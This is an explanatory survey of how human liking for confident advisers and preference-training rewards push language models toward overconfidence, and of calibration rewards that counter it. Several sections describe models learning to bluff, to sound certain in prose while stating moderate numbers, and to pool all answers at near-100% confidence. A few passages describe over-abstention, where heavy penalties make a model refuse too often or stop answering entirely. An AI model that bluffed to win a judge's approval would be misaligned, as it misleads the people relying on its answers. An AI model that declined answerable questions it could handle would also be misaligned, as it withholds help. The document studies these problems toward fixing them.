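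### Advisers who compete for clients

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In experiments of this kind with 24 fictional stocks, two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser (Wake Forest University, 2001). Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for people's tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

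Real advisers, unlike fictional ones, can adapt to what clients like. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), participants sold advice to one another. Advisers were overconfident when each had a single customer and more overconfident when they competed for customers, even when some advisers were better than others. Overconfidence helped them sell their advice.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* quotes an earlier account of an experiment by Moore, in which people guessing weights could buy advice from four advisers over eight rounds. Buyers saw how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's guess. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds as a result. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence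 outweighed this. The escalation disappeared when each buyer could only accept or reject a single adviser. Preference training is closer to the competitive version, because the judge picks one of two answers to the same question.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisers may exaggerate knowingly because they expect to gain by it. But the incentive can also change what people believe. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave people a difficult task and then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. That half also became more confident in private, so they could overstate their performance without bluffing.

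Confidence also affects group decisions. For *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017) built an online game in which players explored street-level photographs of an unknown place, guessed where it was, and said whether they knew the continent, the country or the region. Teammates then discussed their guesses and agreed on one answer. In nearly 12,600 team games, more confident players influenced the answer more than equally accurate teammates did. Teams whose most accurate member was less confident than their least accurate one generally did worse than teams with the same mix of accuracy whose members judged their confidence well.

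Other experiments suggest that people don't dislike uncertainty itself. Gaertig and Simmons, whose work is described in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, separated an adviser's manner from the content of the advice. Participants preferred advisers who seemed confident, but they rated advice that gave a baseball team a 57% chance of winning at least as highly as a flat prediction. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation leaves little doubt. Advisers whose confidence varied more also seemed more expert. Judges like these could reward a model for stating 90% confidence on one question and 40% on the next, as long as it didn't sound timid about either.

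### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested whether confident advisers lose their advantage once people can see that they are wrong. In the first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with a cash prize for accuracy. Each got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right on the first five photographs or wrong by 20 to 40 pounds on each. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five guesses.

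The confident adviser was rated more credible than the modest one when both were right (4.0 against 3.7), but less credible when both were wrong (2.2 against 2.8). This fits the *calibration hypothesis*, which holds that people reward confidence only when it proves justified.

The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser had been. The table shows how far they moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 100% means adopting the advice completely.

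| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Modest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row is small enough to be chance. When feedback was free, people followed the advice according to its accuracy. With no feedback, they followed the confident adviser much further, and accuracy made no difference because they couldn't see it. When people had to pay for feedback, a confident adviser made them less likely to seek evidence that might have shown the confidence was unjustified. They bought feedback an average of 0.6 times out of five with a confident adviser, compared with 1.6 times with a modest one.

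*Confidence as an expression of commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, explains the penalty by treating confidence as a kind of promise that stakes the speaker's reputation. In three of their experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident sender. They were more likely to follow the confident one, but after the advice proved bad they trusted the unconfident one more. The researchers also found that, after a mistake, senders whom participants had followed for their confidence lost more trust than senders followed for their competence.

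How a speaker expresses confidence also matters. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked online participants to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a paid task. The task was judging emotions from photographs of faces in the first experiment and judging ages in a repeat. Some participants read a claim, such as that the confident candidate had done better than the vast majority of people. Others watched a short video in which the confident candidate sat expansively and spoke in a confident voice but didn't mention the task. Participants then learned that both candidates had performed equally badly, and chose again.

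| Experiment | How the candidate showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate at first | Chose the confident candidate after seeing both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (444 people) | Written claim | 68% | 40% |
| First (444 people) | Posture and voice | 69% | 67% |
| Repeat (201 people) | Written claim | 59% | 36% |
| Repeat (201 people) | Posture and voice | 69% | 66% |

The written claim backfired, but the confident manner kept almost all of its advantage. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since a relaxed posture contains no definite claim that a poor score could disprove. When they clearly tied the confident manner to a claim about performance in a later experiment, it backfired too. For language models, the nearest equivalent of a written claim is "95% sure", which anyone can compare with the results. An assured tone or a lot of detail is more like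 posture. If judges penalize only overstated numbers, a model might learn to state moderate numbers in prose that sounds certain.

People can also judge a speaker's confidence by the evidence behind it, rather than by the outcome alone. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, give the example of an eyewitness who confidently identifies the wrong man after mistaking him for his identical twin. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who had been wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who had been right. Participants were judging something close to honesty, which is whether the speaker was as confident as the information warranted. They could do this only because they knew what evidence the speaker had.

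In ordinary preference training, a judge is usually in the same position as Tenney's participants before they saw the scores. The judge picks an answer, moves on to the next pair and may never learn which answer was right. Even if someone discovers an error later, the preference is already in the training data.

### How a slight preference becomes steady pressure

The judge's choices become a training signal in several steps. Developers collect many prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one the judge preferred. They then take a language model, often the one that supervised tuning produced, and replace its last layer so that it outputs a single number instead of a next token. This is the *reward model*. If R is the number it gives to an answer, training minimizes

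loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The loss is low when the preferred answer gets the higher number. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model as the grader, so the chatbot learns from millions of scores that no person has looked at.

Suppose two answers have the same content, but one begins "It is" and the other "I think it is", and judges pick the first 55% of the time. The loss is lowest when σ of the gap between the two scores equals 0.55, which makes the gap log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. This gap is small, but the answer beginning "It is" now scores higher in every comparison of the two wordings.

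Developers usually limit how far training moves the chatbot from its starting point. A smaller value of the setting β allows more movement. At the best compromise between high reward and small movement, the odds of a confident wording against a hedged one are the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap / β). Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, relies on the same relationship. The table uses a starting share of 20% confident wordings.

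| How often judges pick the confident wording | Gap in reward | Confident wordings after training, β = 0.1 | Confident wordings after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 94% | 99.9% |

A judge who prefers the more confident answer 55% of the time can produce a model that sounds confident 93% of the time, because training favours whatever scores higher, even by a small margin.

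Judges also prefer right answers when they can recognize them, and the reward model learns this preference too. But on questions the trained model can't answer, training may mainly improve its wording, so the preference for right answers does the least to offset the pressure to sound sure when the model has no basis for being sure.

In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined preference datasets used for tuning and found that annotators were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the philosophical argument that preference training produces, by design, what Harry Frankfurt defined as bullshit, which is speech indifferent to truth, because it rewards the impression of reliability regardless of truth. DeVilling gives the example of a model that promises a parcel within three to five days although it has no access to shipping data.

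A reward based on judges' choices depends on accuracy wherever judges notice errors. Preference training also doesn't always discourage doubt, since the Tülu 3 models became better at abstaining on most kinds of question during that stage. Researchers can directly measure whether reward models favour confidence for its own sake.

### Testing reward models with identical answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, first confirmed that two preference-tuned models stated higher confidence than the supervised versions they came from. To see whether the reward was the cause, they used RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They added a line to each answer stating a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high or from 0 to 3 for low, and included a prompt explaining the scale.

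The cleanest test scores the same answer twice, changing only the stated confidence, so any difference in score must come from that number. A good judge would favour high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. Leng and colleagues also set quality against confidence by giving the better answer low confidence and the worse answer high confidence. The table converts their counts into percentages.

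| Reward model | Picks the better answer when neither states a confidence | Better answer: favours the high-confidence copy | Worse answer: favours the high-confidence copy | Picks the worse answer when it has high confidence and the better one has low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama 3 reward model (8B) | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tülu 2 DPO (7B) | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

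ArmoRM was the best judge of plain answers, picking the worse one only 8% of the time. Adding misleading confidence scores to the end of the answers raised that to 59%. The bias towards high confidence was much weaker in Tülu 2, a chatbot trained by direct preference optimization whose probabilities serve as an implicit reward model. But Tülu 2 favoured high confidence about equally on better and worse answers.

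A "worse" answer in RewardBench isn't always false, since answers also differ in length and tone. The prompt asked for confidence that the answer was "accurate or helpful", so the stated confidence wasn't necessarily about accuracy alone. Preference datasets of the time rarely contained numerical confidence, so the reward models must have carried over a bias learned from other kinds of text. These models had seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. A stronger judge that can work out the answer itself has less reason to rely on the stated confidence.

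### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. Both apply to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning.

The first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each answer in a preference dataset appears with a high and a low stated confidence, and the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

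The reward model thus learns to score preferred answers higher when they express high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they express low confidence. After this training, the Llama 3 reward model scored the high-confidence copy higher for 64% of better answers and 38% of worse ones, down from 97% and 94%. It still picked the better of two plain answers 82% of the time.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. A program removes the stated confidence, gets a score r for the remaining answer, and compares it with a running average A of recent scores. With the confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

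r + 2 × (r − A) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%. High confidence now raises the reward only for answers that the reward model scores above average.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and tested both on six datasets covering math, science, common sense, counting, misconceptions and professional knowledge. They also trained a comparison version that stated its confidence on some training prompts but was trained with the uncorrected reward model. The table shows the Llama model's average results over the six datasets when it reasoned before answering. The last column is accuracy plus calibration error, which equals the model's average stated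 confidence if it is overconfident throughout.

| Version of Llama 3 | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 58% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 93% |
| Ordinary PPO | 64% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO with stated confidence, uncorrected reward | 64% | 0.35 | 0.54 | 99% |
| PPO-M | 66% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 92% |
| PPO-C | 66% | 0.21 | 0.58 | 87% |

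Ordinary PPO did not worsen calibration in these averages, contrary to what Leng and colleagues write, because accuracy rose and confidence barely moved. The third row is a better test of selection because the biased reward acted directly on the confidence the model stated, which rose to about 99%. When this version answered without reasoning, its AUROC averaged 0.51 and was exactly 0.50 on two of the six datasets. This is pooling, where a reader can't use the stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Mistral model's confidence did not rise this way with reasoning, but it was already about 96% before PPO and had little room to increase.

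Both corrections reduced calibration error, and scores on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But AUROC hardly changed from the supervised model. For Llama, the corrections mostly lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike and didn't help a reader tell them apart.

The reward formulas may explain this. PPO-C's reward is linear in s, so the model maximizes it by stating 100% confidence whenever it predicts that its answer will score above average, and 0% otherwise. The reward gives it no reason to state 60% for an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct. PPO-M has a similar problem, because its retrained reward model learns only whether high or low confidence suits an answer. Both methods also reward confidence in answers the reward model scores highly, so if it gives a fluent falsehood a high score, they teach the model to be confident in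 that falsehood.

A third version, which adds the PPO-M comparisons to direct preference optimization, did better on discrimination. Over the same six datasets, with reasoning, the Mistral model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66 and its calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.18. Ordinary training on the additional data alone reduced the calibration error to 0.24, which accounts for more than half of the fall.

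### What readers infer from the wording

After a model is released, its judges are readers, who seldom see a number and have to infer its confidence from its prose. Even among people, language is an unreliable guide to accuracy. In the geography game, Fu and colleagues found that players' language predicted their confidence better than it predicted their accuracy.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more likely to be right. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

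Length thus works as an unintended confidence signal. Like "I'm certain", it is unreliable, because a model can write three paragraphs about a television station as easily when it is guessing as when it knows the answer. If these readers also supply the preference data, training will favour long explanations even for doubtful answers. Correcting the confidence scores a model states, as Leng and colleagues did, would not change that.

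The experiment also shows that readers respond to honest wording. The information needed for that wording was available inside the model, but the default style did not convey it.

### Training against a listener with something to lose

In 2024 Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced another approach, LACIE, in which one model answers questions and a second model, the listener, decides whether to accept each answer. Training favours wording that leads the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The developer needs an answer key to know which answers are right, but the listener doesn't see the key and has to rely on how each answer sounds.

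A simplified case shows why this changes what training selects. Suppose the listener accepts 90% of confidently worded answers and 30% of hedged ones. The reward is 1 for accepting a right answer, −1 for accepting a wrong one, and 0 for rejecting any answer. The table gives the average reward for each wording.

| What the reward measures | 80% likely to be right: confident | 80% likely to be right: hedged | 20% likely to be right: confident | 20% likely to be right: hedged |
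|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the listener accepts | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| What the listener gains | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.54 | −0.18 |
| What a gullible listener gains, accepting 90% of both | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

The first row resembles ordinary preference training with a judge who can't check the answers. Confident wording gets a higher reward on every question, so the model learns to bluff. In the second row, the model and the listener share an interest, like the hikers with one map. Hedging gets a higher reward on the weak answer because it helps the listener avoid a loss.

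In the third row, the listener is gullible. A wrong answer still lowers the reward, but the wording has no effect on it, so nothing teaches the model to hedge. A listener who rejects everything doesn't teach it to hedge either. The pressure towards honest wording is proportional to the difference in how often the listener accepts the two wordings. Even with a gullible listener, some pressure to abstain remains, because "I don't know" earns 0, while an answer with a 20% chance of being right loses 0.54 on average.

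Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then had people act as the listener. People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model and about as many right ones. The models hedged more on doubtful answers, gave more detail or took a more authoritative tone when they were right, and abstained more often on questions they were likely to get wrong. Detail and tone became informative because using them misleadingly lowered the reward.

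With a single listener, the best wording is still all or nothing. Any answer above 50% should get the wording the listener accepts most, and any answer below it the wording the listener accepts least. Finer distinctions require listeners with different needs. Suppose each listener has a threshold t, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and accepts an answer only if the stated confidence s is above it. A right answer is worth 1 − t to that listener and a wrong one costs t, so cautious listeners lose more from errors. If the chance of being right is p, the average gain over all listeners is

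p × s − s² / 2

which is highest at s = p. For an answer with a 60% chance, stating 60% earns 0.18, while stating 100% earns 0.10 and stating 30% earns 0.135. A model that serves both the casual and the cautious does best by giving its actual chance of being right.

The listener in training is usually another model, and the trained model may learn phrases that persuade this listener but mean something different to people. The human test of LACIE eases this concern for the questions it used. But the people in Tenney's experiments kept choosing the candidate with the confident manner even after seeing the low score. A listener trained to imitate them would accept too many answers given in a confident manner, and the model would be penalized less for wrong answers that came with a definite number the listener had learned to doubt.

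## Which rewards make honest confidence the best strategy?

A developer with an answer key can make honest numbers pay without training against any listeners, by scoring the stated confidence directly. Damani and colleagues add such a score to accuracy-only training. A right answer earns 1 point, and the model then loses its Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. If s is the stated confidence, the reward is

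1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer

−s² for a wrong answer

### Why the honest number earns the most

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. Its average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − s)²] − (1 − p) × s² = p² − (s − p)²

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when s = p and lowers the reward otherwise. An honest report therefore gets an average reward of p², and any misstatement lowers that average by the square of the difference between s and p. The table shows this for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

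| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

Saying 90% instead of 30% adds 0.48 to the reward when the answer is right and subtracts 0.72 when it is wrong, and the answer is wrong more than twice as often as right.

The reward also favours better answers, because p² rises with p. If the model switches from an answer with a 30% chance of being right to one with a 50% chance, and reports its confidence honestly, its average reward rises from 0.09 to 0.25. This depends on the extra point for being right. With the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence.

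Here p is the chance of being right given the information the model can use. If the model that answers 45 of one set of 50 questions correctly and 15 of another 50 can't tell the two sets apart, it does best by always stating 60%, which earns 0.36 per question. If it can tell them apart, stating 90% for the first set and 30% for the second earns an average of 0.45. So the reward favours discrimination as well as calibration, unlike PPO-C's reward, which was highest when the stated confidence was 0% or 100%.

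Guesses that are unlikely to be right earn very little, even when labelled with honest confidence. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, earns less than 0.00001 on average, so training barely favours it over "I don't know". As in pretraining, the pressure towards honesty also weakens as stated confidence nears the honest value, and an error of 5 percentage points lowers the average reward by only 0.0025 per answer.

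### Where the cost falls

A model can state high confidence as easily as low confidence, so the penalty for overstating it has to come from checking the answer. Under the Brier score, raising stated confidence from 30% to 90% improves the expected score by 0.36 if the answer has a 90% chance of being right, and worsens it by 0.36 if the chance is 30%. High confidence is therefore rewarded only when the answer is likely enough to be right, which is the basic condition for an honest signal.

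This most resembles the trade-off model of Számadó and colleagues. The average reward has the same form as the fitness of the hungry chick in their model. It peaks at the honest request and falls with the square of the exaggeration. As in their model, honesty need not be wasteful, because an honest model's average reward is p², which is never negative.

The sparrows' status badges, which other birds police, are another close match. A grader with an answer key is more thorough than the birds because it checks every claim made in training, and its penalty depends on how much confidence the model claimed.

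In Kartik's model of lying costs, senders still gain by being believed, so they exaggerate until the penalty outweighs the gain. Damani and colleagues' reward, by contrast, gives no separate benefit for reporting a high number. If a developer added one, for instance by mixing in a reward model that scores confident answers higher, the trained model would exaggerate too. With a bonus of 0.2 × s, its best report would be p plus 10 percentage points, and it would report 100% for every answer with more than a 90% chance of being correct.

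### Testing the reward on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA. Each original question comes with ten paragraphs, two with the evidence and eight distractions. The researchers removed none, one or both of the evidence paragraphs, each for a third of the questions, and removed distractions as needed to leave eight paragraphs in every case. The training set therefore includes questions the model can work out from the text, questions it can partly work out and questions it has to answer from memory.

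Training used 20,000 examples. The model reasoned, gave an answer, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. For comparison, the researchers trained the same base model with rewards for accuracy only and asked for its confidence only at test time. They also tried four other ways of assigning a confidence to that model's answers. Two used a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier, trained to predict whether each answer was right. One used a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, and one used the average probability of the answer's tokens.

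The table gives results on the modified HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, math, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy-only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
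| … with classifier (cross-entropy) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| … with classifier (squared error) | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| … with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| … with token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The accuracy-only model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the other datasets, the figures were 46% and 0.46. Its AUROC was 0.50 in both cases. A model that claims certainty on every question would produce exactly these numbers. With this kind of pooling, a reader learns nothing from the stated confidence.

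The base model was already overconfident. Its average confidence was about 93%, assuming it was overconfident throughout, and accuracy-only training raised that to about 100%. This is some evidence that accuracy-only training adds to overconfidence, which the experiments with token probabilities couldn't settle. But the model never stated a confidence number during training, so the rise can't come from high numbers appearing alongside right answers and must be a side effect of other changes.

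With the calibration reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.03 and accuracy dropped by less than one point. Outside the training domain, calibration error was 0.21, about half the base model's but still large. The model's confidences there also remained inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers to the same question, the confidences often added up to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than after accuracy-only training.

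The separate classifiers came close on HotpotQA and did worse elsewhere. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model may judge its answers better when it can use the same internal representations that produced them, or that training against its own changing accuracy makes this judgment more robust. They tested neither idea directly.

Telling the trained model to skip the written analysis raised its HotpotQA error from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for accuracy to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

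In a second experiment, which used 15,000 math problems, the calibration error on math was 0.10 with the calibration reward and 0.26 without it. AUROC was 0.67 with the reward and 0.47 without it, and accuracy was nearly the same. The researchers also trained a version that first imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its AUROC on math was higher, at 0.78, perhaps because the imitation stage gave reinforcement learning better attempts to reinforce. But its accuracy on other kinds of question was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the imitation stage.

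### The same incentive as a bet

Squared error is one of many proper scoring rules. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule, which gives a model with stated confidence s a reward of log s for a right answer and log(1 − s) for a wrong one. This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, applied to the model's prediction of its own success instead of its prediction of the next token.

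The researchers describe the reward as a betting game in which a confident answer is a large stake. Before each check, a gambler divides all their money between "right" and "wrong", then doubles the money on the winning side and loses the rest. If a share s is on "right", the gambler's money is multiplied by 2s when the answer is right and by 2(1 − s) when it is wrong. The logarithm of that multiplier is the reward plus a constant. Over many bets, the money grows fastest when s equals the true chance that the answer is right, and a gambler who stakes everything on "right" loses it all on the first wrong answer.

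Near certainty, claiming more confidence risks a large loss for a small gain. Raising a claim from 90% to 99% adds 0.10 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 2.30 if it is wrong, so it increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 96%. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would carry an infinite penalty, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues keep confidence slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%.

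They also have the model write its answer first. Training then treats that answer as fixed, and only the confidence that follows affects the reward, so the model can't improve its score by choosing an answer whose confidence is easier to calibrate.

The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on TriviaQA to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Before training, it mostly stated 8 or higher. The table compares this training method with others, including the corrected preference rewards of Leng and colleagues and the listener training of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, on the same questions.

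| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| PPO-M | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| PPO-C | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| LACIE | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The two corrected preference rewards, which don't peak at the honest number, barely changed the error. The probe's good result shows that the model's activations already contained much of the needed information. The logarithmic reward trained the model to put that information into words, and accuracy stayed at 63%.

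The skill transferred unevenly. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA it stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Other models also kept more error on TriviaQA itself. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's error fell from 0.53 to 0.15, and its AUROC reached 0.91. Its confidence scores ranked its answers very well, but a reader still couldn't take them at face value.

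### From many thresholds to one reward

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a proper scoring rule from the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, even though those penalties only determine when a model should abstain.

Suppose a user wants answers only when the chance of being right is above a threshold t. Wu and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining exactly when p is above t. Now let the model state a confidence s, and let a program answer for every user whose threshold is below s and abstain for the rest. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average reward over all users is

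2s − s² for a right answer

−s² for a wrong answer

Since 2s − s² equals 1 − (1 − s)², this is Damani and colleagues' reward.

The derivation shows why the penalty is squared. If a model has a 30% chance of being right but states 90%, the program answers when it shouldn't for every user with a threshold between 30% and 90%. The loss grows with the threshold, from almost nothing for a user at 31% to 1.18 for a user at 89%. Added up over these users, the loss is 0.36, which is the square of the 0.6 exaggeration.

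Other mixtures of users give other scoring rules. If more users have thresholds near 0 or 1, the result is a logarithmic reward like the one in *Rewarding Doubt*, plus an incentive to be right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that every such mixture makes honest confidence optimal and never gives a worse answer a higher expected reward. They also prove the converse, that any smooth reward with these properties is a weighted average over thresholds, plus at most a fixed bonus for being right.

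Their condition means that raising the stated confidence slightly from any level s must lose s / (1 − s) times as much reward on a wrong answer as it gains on a right one. This ratio is three at 75% and nine at 90%, the same as the penalties Kalai and colleagues attach to those thresholds.

Honest confidence is the best strategy under every reward that meets this condition, but these rewards can differ greatly in how strongly they encourage it. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with a range of them. On math problems, the squared-error reward produced well-calibrated confidence. A reward that barely penalized overstatement left the model almost as overconfident as accuracy-only training did, even though honesty was still the best strategy. On medium-difficulty problems, training with the squared-error reward gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for accuracy-only training.

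### Results from training on averaged thresholds

Wu and colleagues first tried the more direct method of putting a random threshold in each prompt and penalizing errors based on it. But the model's refusal and error rates barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

Averaging over thresholds worked much better. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on math problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The table reports a smoothed version of calibration error.

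| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before this training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B, accuracy-only | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 4B, averaged thresholds | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

The small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5 but was better at telling which of its answers were right. Knowing the answer and judging one's own answer are at least partly separate abilities, and a reward can improve a model's judgment of its answers without much change in its ability to find the right ones.

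On SimpleQA's short factual questions, which were unlike anything in its training, the model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and its error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. It answered only 6% of these questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means it was still badly overconfident.

Wu and colleagues found another good confidence estimate in the *critic*, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. When the reward is 1 for a right answer, that prediction is a probability of being right, and the critic learns it by minimizing squared error. Its calibration error was 0.06 on BeyondAIME, so accuracy-only training had produced calibrated confidence there, but in a network that doesn't write the answer. The critic's calibration transferred poorly to SimpleQA, where its error was 0.67.

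They also had the model rate each step of a solution. Only the final answer was known to be right or wrong, so they combined the ratings into one number and scored that. Multiplying the ratings lets the model give a suitably low score to a solution that is probably wrong while still rating every step as fairly safe. For example, ten steps rated 80% each give 11% overall. Using the lowest rating instead pushes the model to rate its weakest step low. AUROC for individual steps was 0.79 with the lowest rating and 0.74 with the product.

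### Training on penalties for wrong answers

A developer who only needs a model to decline when unsure can penalize errors directly, without having it state a confidence number. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call this Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B with each of five penalties and tested the copies on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

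| Cost of an error, L | Right | Declined | Wrong | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and reduced right answers by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced right answers by 19 points and wrong answers by only 2.5, but the model still scored higher under the penalty of 10 than it would have if it had kept answering as it did at 5.

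In a simpler test on logic puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty of 1 declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to under 2%. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether.

In theory, a calibrated model that states its confidence can do the same job, because a program can withhold every answer whose confidence is below the cut-off for a given penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by training the same model with Damani and colleagues' reward. With no penalty the two approaches were about equal, and with small penalties direct training was slightly better. At a penalty of 10, where the cut-off is 91%, the confidence model answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 2.6% incorrectly, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the directly trained model.

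The figures suggest this happened because the model placed a large share of its answers in one narrow confidence band. Raising the cut-off from 67% to 83% made almost no difference to how many answers the program withheld, so the model hardly ever stated a number in that range. Raising it again to 91% removed 41% of all answers. About 92% of those were right, so they narrowly deserved to pass. The model's numbers were only slightly too low, but no cut-off could separate the stronger answers from the weaker ones within that band.

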